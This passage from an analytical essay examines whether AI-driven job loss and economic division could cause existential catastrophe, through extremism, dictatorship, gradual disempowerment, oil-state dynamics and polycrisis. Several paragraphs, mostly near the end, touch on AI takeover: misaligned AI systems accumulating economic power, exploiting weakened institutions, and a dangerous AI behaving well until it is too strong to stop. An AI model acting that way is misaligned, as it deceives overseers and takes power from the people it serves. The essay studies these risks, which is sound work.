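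An earlier version of this research, *We Were The Robots* (2019), found that people exposed to automation were also less satisfied with democracy and less confident that they could influence politics. They may stop taking part in politics, so discontent over automation can weaken a democracy without producing riots or a large radical party.

There is stronger evidence that banking crises move votes to the extremes. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) covers 827 elections in 20 rich democracies between 1870 and 2014, though its data on extremist parties start in 1919. On average, far-right parties won about 6 per cent of the vote in the five years before a crisis and about 10 per cent in the five years after it. With growth and inflation held constant, the increase is smaller, at about 30 per cent of the pre-crisis share. The far left made no comparable gain. Street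 protests also increased after crises, and government majorities shrank.

Ordinary recessions had little or no such effect. Funke and colleagues also looked at severe slumps without a banking crisis, in which output per head fell by an average of 5.8 per cent a year, and found much weaker political consequences. Hardship alone therefore cannot explain the swing to the far right. Blame plausibly explains part of the difference, because voters can hold bankers and the politicians who rescue them responsible for a crash, while a fall in world trade has no obvious culprit. Mass unemployment caused by AI might resemble a banking crisis in this respect, since people would know which companies had built the systems and who had grown rich from them.

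These studies concern industrial robots and bank failures, and AI may affect politics differently. A comparable test would need elections held after many people had lost their jobs to AI, and by late 2026 total employment had barely changed. Robots mostly replaced factory workers, whereas the clearest warning signs from AI so far concern young people seeking office jobs. Graduates who cannot start a career may favour different parties than laid-off factory workers do. They are also more likely to have the skills and contacts to organize a movement, which Esteban and colleagues regard as the main thing poor people lack. But people with savings and educated families have more to lose from disorder.

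### Why the Depression destroyed some democracies

The Great Depression shows that hardship can push a country as far as dictatorship. Hitler's party won 2.6 per cent of the German vote in 1928, 18.3 per cent in 1930 and 37 per cent in July 1932, when about six million Germans were out of work. By the end of 1934, Germany, Austria, Estonia and Latvia had become dictatorships. But the United States stayed democratic with unemployment at 23 per cent, and so did Denmark and Norway, where about three in ten union members were out of work. Mussolini had taken power in Italy in 1922, seven years before the Depression began.

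*Climate of Hate*, a study of far-right votes and hate crimes in Germany, reviews research that links unemployment to support for both the Nazis and the Communists in 1932, although the link with the Nazi vote seems to be absent in 1930. Gary King and co-authors found in 2008 that unemployed people leaned towards the Communists, while shopkeepers, small farmers and other struggling people who still had work turned disproportionately to the Nazis. Fear of becoming poorer may have won Hitler more votes than unemployment itself. If job losses from AI have a similar effect, anger could spread well beyond the people who lose their jobs.

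Alan de Bromhead, Barry Eichengreen and Kevin O'Rourke compared elections across countries in the 1920s and 1930s. They found that slumps helped the far right more in young democracies, in countries that already had extremist parties, where small parties could easily enter parliament and, above all, where governments let the slump continue.

Decisions by a few politicians also mattered. Hitler never won a majority in a free election, and his party's vote had fallen to 33 per cent by November 1932. President Hindenburg made him chancellor on 30 January 1933 because conservative politicians thought they could control him. On the same day, Denmark's governing parties made a deal with a rival farmers' party that devalued the currency, supported farmers and prepared the way for a major reform of social insurance. Denmark remained a democracy until the German invasion.

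AI could make a response like Denmark's easier to afford. Output would rise if AI did the work, whereas in the early 1930s it had collapsed and many governments believed they had to cut spending. In Bocconi's account, Colantone similarly says that firms that adopt robots tend to be successful, so in principle they produce the resources for redistribution. But a government would still have to tax those firms and support people for as long as the jobs did not return, and the interwar elections suggest that lasting hardship is especially dangerous.

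War also depended on leaders' choices. Hitler had written in the 1920s that Germany should conquer land in the east, and the Depression helped him gain the power to attempt it. The new rulers of Austria, Estonia and Latvia started no wars. Hard times can even make governments less willing to fight, as in Britain and the United States, which were slow to rearm in the 1930s. But without the Depression, a war that killed roughly 70 million people might not have happened. This is the best historical evidence that economic breakdown can contribute to a global catastrophe, though it is a single case, in which a defeated and resentful great power had a weak democracy and a leader set on conquest.

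### From national turmoil to global collapse

The Second World War killed about 3 per cent of the world's population, but by the late 1950s both West Germany and Japan produced more per person than before the war. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans in the fourteenth century, and their societies recovered too. For economic polarization to end in permanent collapse, it would have to cause much worse destruction than either and leave the survivors unable to rebuild.

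Multiplying the steps shows how demanding this is. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI has a 30 per cent chance of displacing workers on a massive scale. Suppose this has a 10 per cent chance of bringing an extremist government or a state collapse to a nuclear power, that such an upheaval has a 5 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, and that humanity has a 2 per cent chance of never recovering from that war:

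0.3 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00003

The chance of a nuclear war by this path is then 0.15 per cent, and the chance of permanent collapse is 0.003 per cent. If each of the four guesses is three times too low, the chance of permanent collapse rises to about 0.24 per cent. Nobody knows the right numbers, but this path would be a major existential risk only if every step were fairly likely.

Nuclear weapons are the best reason to think the next great upheaval could be worse than the last. Hitler needed six years to rearm before he started a world war, but an extremist who took power in Washington, Moscow or Beijing would inherit a nuclear arsenal immediately. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Other researchers dispute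 how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. Even by Xia's estimate, billions would survive, and some countries, such as Australia, could probably still feed themselves.

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it had nearly 30,000 nuclear warheads, with strategic weapons in four of the republics that became independent. Output fell steeply and soldiers went unpaid, yet no government or terrorist group is known to have obtained a stolen warhead. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent their warheads to Russia. This success does not prove that another nuclear power's breakup would end as safely, particularly as the United States paid for much of the work. If AI threw many countries into turmoil at once, fewer would be stable enough to help.

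AI could also make a dictatorship much harder to end. Dictators have usually depended on soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to obey. When the Romanian army changed sides in December 1989, Nicolae Ceaușescu's regime fell within hours. A dictator whose surveillance and weapons ran on obedient AI would need far fewer people to cooperate, and might hold power indefinitely. If economic division led to political breakdown, permanent dictatorship would therefore be a more plausible existential outcome than physical collapse. It could also happen without polarization, because a small group that controlled such systems could seize power in a country where nearly everyone still had a job.

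## How people could lose power when their work is not needed

People could lose power without a coup and without anyone planning it, which may be harder to notice than a dictator seizing power. This kind of disempowerment leads more directly to an existential catastrophe than unrest or war does, because people who have lost all influence can no longer repair the damage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilization and have no realistic way of regaining it. Dependence on machines is not enough to meet these conditions. For example, modern cities cannot function without electricity, but their residents can still change the laws that govern power companies.

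### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. It argues that governments, markets and media serve people as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot function without people. A government that lets its citizens starve loses taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and a company that mistreats its staff loses them to a rival. Officials can also delay carrying out an order they find monstrous. People easily overlook this protection because every society so far has had it.

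AI that did the work of taxpayers, soldiers and clerks would remove the protection. It would also weaken deliberate control, because consumers without an income cannot boycott companies, and a government that ignores an election has less to fear if no strike can hurt it. Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions already reward some things that harm people, and that AI could pursue those rewards more effectively than human employees do. For example, AI could help a company that profits from addictive games make them far more addictive.

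Each step in handing work and decisions to AI can be reasonable for whoever takes it. If AI managers make better and faster decisions, a firm that insists on human managers loses customers, and a country that bans AI managers falls behind its neighbours.

### Relative and absolute losses

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people's share of resources and decisions shrinks, but they may live as well as before or better. In the absolute form, they can no longer get what they need.

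Suppose people control 90 per cent of spending, and automated companies that no one controls account for the rest. If people's income grows by 2 per cent a year and the companies' by 20 per cent, after 30 years people are 81 per cent richer but control only about 6 per cent of spending, which is relative disempowerment. It could become absolute if the companies competed with people for land and energy. If people spend half their budget on rent, food and fuel, and those prices quadruple while others stay the same, their old standard of living costs two and a half times as much. Despite their higher income, they can afford 28 per cent less than at the start.

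People could lose influence over culture and government in the same way. AI systems might produce most songs, news and political arguments, and many people's closest companions might be machines. Until now, beliefs that ruined their followers have tended to die out with them, but that limit would not apply to ideas that AI systems pass to one another. A state run by AI might provide excellent services under laws too complex for any citizen to follow. At worst, it would treat its population as an expense or a security problem.

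Whether the relative form could be an existential catastrophe depends on what people value. Someone who cares mainly about welfare may see nothing terrible in a rich, well-run world where humans decide very little, but someone who cares about self-government may consider that future ruined even if its inhabitants are content.

### How one loss could lead to another

Citizens who lost their economic power could try to regain it by voting. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would work, because economic, cultural and political power reinforce one another. Companies enriched by AI can pay for lobbying and campaigns, and the resulting laws help them grow. AI-made media can persuade people that handing more decisions to AI is sensible. Policies meant to help can also leave people vulnerable in new ways. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the state alone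 for their livelihoods. Workers who lose their savings today can still earn a living, but people whose work nobody wants would have no other way to support themselves if the payments stopped.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral starts in culture, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. As evidence, it claims that social media algorithms have radicalized politics and shifted elections. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because users' political attitudes hardly changed when researchers switched them to a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram for three months around the 2020 American election.

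Feedback between the economy, culture and the state can also protect people. Voters with money, for example, can use it to defend their votes, then vote to protect their money. Feedback amplifies whatever change comes first, so it cannot by itself explain why that change would be for the worse. The argument assumes that AI would weaken people's position in all three at about the same time, so that they could not use their strength in one to recover the others. That assumption about timing is plausible for a technology that can write laws, films and business plans.

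An older argument in AI safety is that automated companies could cause human extinction. These companies would mine ore, make chips, generate power and build robots, and would trade mostly with one another. Once they could supply everything they needed, people would have nothing to offer them and no leverage over what they did. Their waste could kill everyone without any company intending it, because people need air, water and temperatures within narrow limits and machines do not. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Andrew Critch, whose personal estimate of the chance of extinction by this kind of gradual replacement is about 50 per cent. The scenario requires that robots can do all physical work and that no human owner or government restrains the companies while they still depend on people.

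### Carvalho's human elite

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) thinks that other people are the more pressing danger. In his scenario, a small elite keeps control of AI and no longer needs everyone else. He calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome, and describes three "amplifiers" that could turn ordinary automation into a catastrophe.

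The first way people could lose power is through economic concentration. Carvalho expects governments that fear falling behind China to exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, and to give them money and protection. The companies could then buy their suppliers and charge their customers more. Suppose a firm pays its accountants $8 million a year, and an AI company offers to do the work for $2 million. The firm dismisses the accountants. A year later the AI company raises its price to $7 million, and the firm pays because rebuilding the department would cost more. The AI company could also punish a firm, or a whole country, by cutting off access.

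This only works if customers cannot switch to a rival. Carvalho admits that cheap, capable AI would weaken the threat considerably, and he thought this became more likely in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that anyone could download. Even then, he argues, a few companies might dominate the services built on AI models, much as Google and Amazon dominated the internet without owning its cables.

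The second amplifier, the breaking of democratic and egalitarian institutions, does not depend on how many companies there are. Feudal lords were brutal, but they needed peasants to grow their food. Industrialists needed literate workers who were fit enough for the job. Owners of advanced AI and robots would need neither, so they would have no material reason to support schools, hospitals or a basic income. AI would also make protest easier to suppress. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and co-authors, who found that Chinese local governments buy facial-recognition systems after unrest and that these purchases reduce unrest.

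Carvalho imagines a rich family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then grow its food and run its household. The family sells nothing, so the state has no transactions to tax. A completely self-sufficient household is implausible, since its robots would need chips, metals and spare parts from all over the world. Carvalho also suggests, more plausibly, that the elite might trade within a closed club. A government could still tax the club's land and factories if its officials and police did not answer to the club's members.

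The third amplifier is a collapse in human productivity. Carvalho gives the example of a program that used to beat half the entrants in coding contests and now beats 85 per cent. A student who hears this may decide not to learn to code. If enough students decide the same, the program might beat 95 per cent of the next generation without improving. People who leave the hard parts of a subject to AI may also never develop the judgement needed for advanced work, and children in neighbourhoods where no one works have fewer skilled people to learn from.

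Carvalho names the devastation of indigenous societies under colonial rule as the closest precedent. The comparison only weakly supports this mechanism, because colonizers took land and children by force and brought deadly diseases, whereas the students in his example choose not to learn. More encouragingly, Carvalho notes that players of the board game Go studied the programs that beat them and became better. But people play Go for its own sake, and fewer may study accountancy if it no longer leads to a job. The slowdown in hiring young Americans for occupations exposed to AI could start a decline in skills, though no study has yet shown a general loss.

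### The intelligence curse and the oil states

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI to oil. Some governments that live off oil neglect their people because they do not depend on their taxes. They argue that powerful organizations invest in people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because people can threaten the organization's hold on power. AI that replaced workers would remove the first reason, and states and companies that lived off AI would behave like oil states.

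Drago and Laine add that AI would freeze the social order. Money is a poor way to get talent today, because gifted people are rare, hard to recognize and often devoted to their own projects. With AI, anyone with enough money could run a thousand copies of a brilliant AI researcher. Outsiders could then no longer rise by being cleverer than the rich, and a family's rank might depend permanently on what its ancestors owned when AI arrived. Drago and Laine's best case is a society like Norway but richer and more static, where everyone shares the proceeds but few can change anything, and their worst case is extinction.

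*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should tax AI before they lose interest in their citizens. It states that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which the United Nations ranks among countries with very high human development. Their citizens mainly lack political power. Oil money can make a population comfortable and still leave it unable to resist its ruler. Kuwait's citizens, for example, have free health care and a good chance of a government job, but the emir suspended their elected parliament in May 2024 for up to four years.

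Political scientists have long disputed whether oil causes dictatorship. In 2001, Michael Ross published a comparison of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income, religion and other differences. He suggested that oil lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil countries might have been undemocratic anyway. They followed countries over many decades, in some cases from before they had any oil, and found that growing dependence on resources did not make them more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took over the oil industry from foreign companies and began to collect most of the profits.

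Ross and Andersen argue that a resource harms democracy when its revenue goes directly to the rulers. If they are right, a government that owned the leading AI systems would be more dangerous than one that taxed many private companies. But Thad Dunning has argued that oil revenue can also help democracy, as it may have done in Venezuela after 1958, because rich people fear voters less when oil pays for public spending. AI profits might not have this effect if the rich owned the AI, since voters would then be demanding wealth that belonged to the rich.

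Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. The record of oil states suggests that new revenue does more to keep unaccountable rulers in power than to free accountable ones from public control. However, even Norway's government still relies on Norwegians to staff its hospitals, courts and army, and no oil state has ever been able to do without people's work. The evidence therefore covers only part of what Drago and Laine fear.

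### Why elites gave workers the vote

Carvalho's argument about democracy relies on a theory that Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson published in 2000. They argue that European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century, knowing that poorer voters would tax them, because the elites feared revolution and could not calm workers with promises alone. Workers can threaten a revolt only at certain times, such as during a slump, and they know that the elite may withdraw its concessions once the danger passes, so the elite gives them the vote to make the concessions last.

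In simplified form, workers accept promises without the vote if

q × T ≥ R

where q is the share of years in which they could revolt, T is what the elite hands over in those years, and R is what a revolution would gain them per year, after its costs. Suppose T is 50 and R is 30. If workers can threaten revolt in one year out of five, promises are worth only 10 a year to them, so the elite must share power to avoid a revolution. If they can threaten it in four years out of five, promises are worth 40, and the elite can keep the peace without giving them the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson explain Germany this way: its labour movement was so strong that workers could trust the state to keep paying for social insurance, even without full democracy.

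AI could reduce R to zero. If robots guard the elite and run the factories, a revolt would fail and a strike would cost the owners little, so the elite would not need to offer people money or the vote.

The riots described in the last section partly support the theory. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that English constituencies close to the Swing riots were more likely to elect supporters of voting reform in 1831. But fear of the poor was not the only motive. Carvalho notes rival theories in which one part of the elite gives more people the vote to gain an advantage over another part, or to get a government that builds sewers rather than handing out favours. Women in many countries won the vote even though no government expected them to start a revolution. If elites also extend rights out of rivalry or conviction, those rights could outlast the threat of revolt.

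The theory explains why elites share power, but not how they could take it back. An elite that wanted to abolish elections would have to act against courts, officials and voters who could still resist. Treating people decently would also cost a smaller share of output. If AI made the economy ten times as large, a tenth of output could give everyone today's average income, so even a mildly generous elite might pay for it. People would then be comfortable, but their income would depend on the elite's continued goodwill.

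### Votes, property and pensions

People can legally vote and own property without having a job. Pensioners in rich countries do little paid work, yet they vote in large numbers and governments hesitate to cut their pensions. The same could be true of a whole population that lived on investments or public payments.

However, pensioners live in societies that depend on workers, and most of those workers have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. If nobody worked, no group of citizens could defend the others by going on strike. Governments can also treat economic dependence as a reason to exclude people. Until 1918, British men who received poor relief generally lost the right to vote, though democracies now let unemployed people vote.

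Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital will not keep people in charge either. Europe's landed aristocrats owned most of the wealth when the Industrial Revolution began, but they gradually lost their leading position to industrialists who understood the new economy. Spreading savings across the whole stock market protects investors only if the fastest-growing companies sell shares to the public. An AI adviser could help people invest well, which weakens Millidge's point about understanding the economy, but they would still need courts and police that obeyed the law to enforce their property rights.

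### AI that does what people want

The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that it is hard to see how humanity as a whole could lose control if AI systems reliably obeyed people, because leaders could ask their AI advisers whether they were losing power and what to do about it. It rates a gradual loss of control as about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also questions whether handing over decisions would be bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent and a well-designed AI might govern better.

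Defenders of the gradual scenario reply that an AI adviser can be honest and still fail to help. Every company may learn from its AI that they would all be better off slowing down together, but any company that slowed down alone would fall behind. They also ask whom a government's AI would obey. Officials in Britain act in the name of the king, but no monarch has refused to approve a law since 1708. If government AI similarly acted in the name of elected leaders but served the institution, those leaders might sign whatever it put in front of them.

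The British example also supports the other side, because kings lost power through open conflict rather than a smooth drift that they failed to notice. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II fled in 1688 after an invasion. Later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to these two. If presidents and chief executives are as attached to power as kings were, they would probably notice if they were losing it and fight to keep it.

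Obedient AI makes it much less likely that machines end up in charge, but it does little to prevent Carvalho's scenario. An AI that serves its owner preserves the owner's power, and most people would not own an AI that gave them much power.

Popular resistance could also interrupt the process. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe almost unopposed. He argues that every feedback in their account makes things worse, even though people have fought back against technology that threatened them, as the Luddites and the Swing rioters did. The workers AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who can organize better than farm labourers could. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union perhaps absorbing job losses better than the United States, which would make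 a single worldwide loss of power less likely.

Jedlička is right that a smooth, uniform decline is improbable, but resistance can fail, as it did for the Luddites and the Swing rioters. He himself expects that people whose livelihoods depend on AI could form a powerful bloc to defend it. Much depends on whether people resist while employers and governments still need them. They have the most leverage in the early stages, but the danger may also seem least urgent then.

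### Does unemployment cause the loss of power?

Grace gives a reason to think that unemployment is mainly a symptom of AI outcompeting people more broadly. People use their abilities to gain influence by earning wages, investing, forming alliances, persuading others and taking part in politics. AI agents that were better at everything and had goals of their own would beat people at all of these. She finds it implausible that humans could be unemployable yet still succeed at political strategy. If people lost only their jobs, she expects a terrible upheaval but probably not extinction.

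Kulveit and colleagues give work a larger role than Grace does, because they think institutions serve people partly to obtain their labour. Carvalho treats the end of that need as the central cause of people losing power, as do Drago and Laine. Their arguments support the claim that economic division is itself dangerous, while Grace's mostly supports the claim that AI with the wrong goals is dangerous.

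Oil states are the closest test of what happens when people lose their economic value without AI being better than them at politics. They suggest that such people can live well with little say in government. This is evidence that economic dependence matters regardless of AI's political skill, but not that people would go extinct.

In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, Jess Whittlestone considers what would follow if the danger of losing jobs were lost power rather than lost income. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which maps how AI disasters might unfold, describes a path on which people lose their jobs, cannot pay for basic needs and so lose their autonomy. A basic income would block that path. But Whittlestone points out that giving people money within the existing system does not give them power over it. She suggests asking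 which jobs humans should keep in order to stay in control, perhaps in politics and infrastructure. By that measure, a few thousand judges and generals might matter more than millions of clerks, even though far more clerks' livelihoods are at stake.

One reader of her essay objected that humans keep gaining new abilities. Nobody could read 10,000 years ago or program 500 years ago, so people using AI may learn to do things nobody can yet imagine. That is possible, but new abilities preserve people's bargaining power only if AI cannot soon learn them too. The reader also conceded that the speed of change might leave people little time to adapt.

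### What partial automation could do

Much of the disempowerment argument assumes that machines can do nearly everything, but some steps could follow from a divided labour market alone.

| Step | Automation it requires |
|---|---|
| AI companies squeeze firms that have dismissed their staff | Partial |
| Displaced workers lose the power to strike | Partial: machines need only do those workers' jobs |
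| Young people stop learning skills | Partial: they need only expect AI to beat them |
| Concentrated wealth buys more political influence | Partial, if few people own the AI |
| Rulers can do without loyal soldiers, police and officials | Full automation of those jobs, which could come before the rest |
| Governments can do without taxes on wages | Nearly full |
| A machine economy can sustain itself without people | Full, including robots |

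A simple calculation shows why governments would rely on taxes from work until late in the decline of labour's share of income. Suppose a government taxes income from work at 30 per cent and income from capital at 15 per cent. With a labour share of 60 per cent, work provides 75 per cent of its revenue. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, where the labour share falls to about 45 per cent, work still provides 62 per cent. Work's contribution falls below a tenth only when the labour share drops to about 5 per cent.

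Strikes can fail well before the work itself stops being needed. In August 1981 President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 American air traffic controllers who had refused to end a strike, and supervisors and military controllers kept most flights running. The country still needed air traffic control, but it could replace those controllers. AI could weaken book-keepers and programmers in the same way while electricians kept their bargaining power. Workers who still had leverage might then be well paid and have little reason to use it for those who had lost theirs, so polarization among workers could help an elite.

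AI may also change decisions before it replaces the people who make them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that workers will first face competition from teams of people and AI assistants. If members of those teams let the AI's judgements replace their own, and their speed lets them outcompete others, important work could gradually move away from human values even while people are still employed to do it. The study examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found severe potential for such patterns in fewer than one in a thousand. That rate is low, but people have a very large number of conversations with AI.

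The steps that require only partial automation could in principle be reversed, because employers would still need some workers and governments would still need taxpayers and soldiers. But these steps could become permanent if full automation followed quickly, because whoever had gained control of AI companies, the police and the media by then would no longer need anyone's cooperation to keep it.

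## How economic division could make other dangers worse or better

Economic division could be a risk factor, meaning that it makes catastrophes from other causes more likely. Even a temporary division could do this if another danger struck while it lasted. But division could also turn voters against AI companies and slow dangerous research, which would make the world safer.

### Calculating the added risk

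The amount of risk that polarization adds is

added risk = P(severe polarization) × [P(catastrophe with it) − P(catastrophe without it)]

where P stands for probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 40 per cent chance of causing severe polarization, and that this would raise the chance of some other catastrophe from 5 to 6 per cent. Polarization then adds 0.4 × (6 − 5), or 0.4 percentage points, and the overall chance of catastrophe is 5.4 per cent. If polarization instead lowered the chance from 5 to 4 per cent, the result would be minus 0.4 points.

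The difference in brackets is easy to get wrong because it must compare a divided world with an undivided one in which AI is equally powerful. Suppose AI is as likely to become powerful as to stay modest, and the chance of a catastrophe is 9 per cent with powerful AI and 1 per cent with modest AI, whether or not society is divided. Suppose also that powerful AI has an 80 per cent chance of dividing the economy, and modest AI a 20 per cent chance. A catastrophe then happens in 7.4 per cent of divided worlds and 2.6 per cent of undivided ones. Division would look very dangerous, although the difference in AI's power explains the whole gap.

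Some arguments do not clearly separate the dangers of automation from those of polarization. *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, an article from the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes widespread automation as making other AI risks more likely and harder to handle. AI systems could more easily gather the resources to disempower people if they already ran important parts of the economy, and automated research could produce new weapons faster than defences. Both dangers would remain even if governments shared the gains from automation equally, so they are reasons to worry about automation rather than polarization.

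### Small harms that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how economic harm could combine with other dangers. It contrasts two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is a single abrupt event, such as a superintelligent AI turning on humanity. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock, which a healthier society might have survived, causes an irreversible collapse.

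Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, too fast for workers to adjust, and few new jobs have appeared because AI systems maintain and improve themselves. Meanwhile, fake videos and propaganda have ruined public debate, governments watch their citizens constantly, and hackers break in through household appliances. Cyberattacks then cut power to billions of people's homes. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments are too busy with crises at home to act together, so regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

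In this story, cyberattacks set off the collapse, and job losses are only one of society's several weaknesses. Economic division counts as a risk factor here only if the same attacks would do less damage in a society where most people still had secure work.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is so interconnected that trouble in one region quickly spreads everywhere, as Covid did. This explains why a collapse might be global, but not why it would be permanent. World output fell by about 3 per cent in 2020 but passed its earlier level the next year, and the trade links that spread the disruption also carried vaccines.

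Bales (2025) argues in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that AI could cause several distinct harms, which could make one another much worse and together lead to an existential catastrophe. Suppose cyberattacks alone would do 10 units of harm and mass unemployment alone 20. If the two together did 50, their interaction would account for the extra 20.

Bales describes four ways such harms could weaken a society's ability to respond to other harms, two of which come from economic division. Inequality could drive more people to compete for a place in the elite, and those who failed might try to overthrow it with support from others who felt left out. Rich people could also lose interest in solving problems that they can pay to avoid, for example by going to a private hospital when an accident shuts the public one. The other two ways are that repeated emergencies could exhaust governments and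 that disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what is wrong.

An economically divided society would be more exposed to an AI takeover. If a few people or companies held most of the power, the AI systems working for them would start with much of it. Weakened institutions would also be slower to notice an attempted takeover and agree on a response. A less capable AI could therefore succeed.

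Neither philosopher estimates a probability. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to find the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, and leaves likelihood to later research. Bales claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve study, and compares studying it to NASA working out how a space mission could fail.

Bales deliberately focuses on cases that go badly, so the model cannot show whether AI's harms would make society more vulnerable on balance. Bales concedes that dramatic accidents could lead to careful regulation, and that a polycrisis could make people warier of a takeover, but doubts that this wariness would outweigh the damage.

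### Money and trust in an emergency

A divided country might have less money for emergencies if income shifted from wages to profits, which governments tax less heavily. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the judgements of 272 experts, quotes one participant who lists a shrinking tax base, social spending and political instability among the indirect effects of inequality and worse jobs. This is one person's opinion, and some defences are cheap. Britain launched its AI safety taskforce in 2023 with £100 million, less than 0.01% of public spending. Responding to a pandemic costs far more. The British government spent over £300 billion on Covid.

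Trust may matter as much as money. In 2022 Thomas Bollyky and co-authors compared 177 countries and found fewer Covid infections where people had more trust in their government and in one another. Official pandemic-preparedness scores did not predict infection rates. Frank Elgar and co-authors compared 84 countries early in the pandemic and found more deaths where incomes were more unequal. These studies fit the argument that inequality reduces trust and that distrust leads to more deaths, but they do not prove it, because countries differ in many other ways.

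Responding to an AI emergency might depend less on public trust than responding to an engineered virus. To stop the virus, a government needs millions of people to change their behaviour, but to shut down a dangerous AI system it might need only one company and the operators of a few data centres to cooperate.

In an early 2026 poll reported in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63 per cent of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that has hardly changed since 2023. Total employment held up over the same period, so mass job losses cannot have caused this distrust, although they could deepen it.

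### Skilled recruits for violence

Sterri and Skjelbred point out in their *Philosophy of AI* paper *Automation and Its Discontents* that the danger of people misusing AI depends on how widely available AI is and how many skilled people are willing to do harm with it. Unemployment among the highly educated could increase that number.

Efraim Benmelech, Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor studied Palestinian suicide attacks between 2000 and 2006 and found that when unemployment was high, armed groups recruited better-educated and more experienced attackers, who struck more important targets. Earlier research had found little connection between poverty and the number of attacks. Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog similarly found that engineers were heavily over-represented among violent Islamists, but less so in Saudi Arabia, where engineers could find good jobs.

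This is the best evidence for any of the mechanisms, and it concerns educated people at the start of their careers, the group that AI may be shutting out of work. But some skilled people turn to violence without economic hardship. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, recruited scientists and doctors while Japan's economy was booming. AI could also make skilled recruits less important by giving expertise to unskilled ones. In that case, keeping biologists employed would offer less protection than keeping dangerous instructions out of AI systems.

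### Cooperation between countries

Hardship set countries against one another in the Great Depression. The United States raised tariffs in 1930, several trading partners retaliated, and in 1933, 66 countries met in London but failed to agree on a common plan for recovery. Colantone and Stanig found that British regions hit harder by competition from Chinese imports voted more heavily to leave the European Union in 2016. If people lost jobs to foreign AI systems, they might react similarly.

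However, a country can reject one form of international cooperation and still take part in others. In November 2023 Britain, which had left the European Union, hosted the first AI Safety Summit, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to work together on AI's risks.

Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that automation could raise tension between countries and so make nuclear war more likely. They cite a study by Dario Caldara and Matteo Iacoviello, but it mainly examines how such tension affects investment and employment, and offers little evidence that unemployment causes tension.

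### Pressure to race for growth

Voters without work might demand growth whatever the risks, and a government that paid their benefits out of AI profits might hesitate to restrain the companies that earned them. Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen found in 2010 that when unemployment rose in an American state, people there searched the internet less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". Job losses from AI could similarly distract people from its other dangers. But they might also draw attention to those dangers, because AI would be the cause of both.

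A government that depended on AI profits could still accept a pause in training new models, because companies could keep earning money from the models they already had. The pause would be harder to accept if the government had promised benefits that only further growth could pay for.

The United States is racing to develop AI even without mass unemployment. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that President Trump has resisted a slowdown because of concerns that China would gain an advantage. In the poll they describe, about eight in ten adults said protecting workers should be an extremely or very important priority in the government's approach to AI, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. So far, worry about jobs seems to be making voters less supportive of the race.

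### Could unrest lead to a ban?

Sterri and Skjelbred see these dangers but argue that anger over automation could make humanity safer by building support for an international ban on research into the most advanced AI. They start from a proposal by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne to use AI accidents as warnings to persuade the world to accept such a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred object that a warning may never come, because a dangerous AI could behave well until it was too strong to stop. Companies could also dismiss a small accident as a fixable technical fault. Mass job losses would be harder to dismiss, and they could bring trade unions and small businesses into a campaign that has so far attracted mainly specialists.

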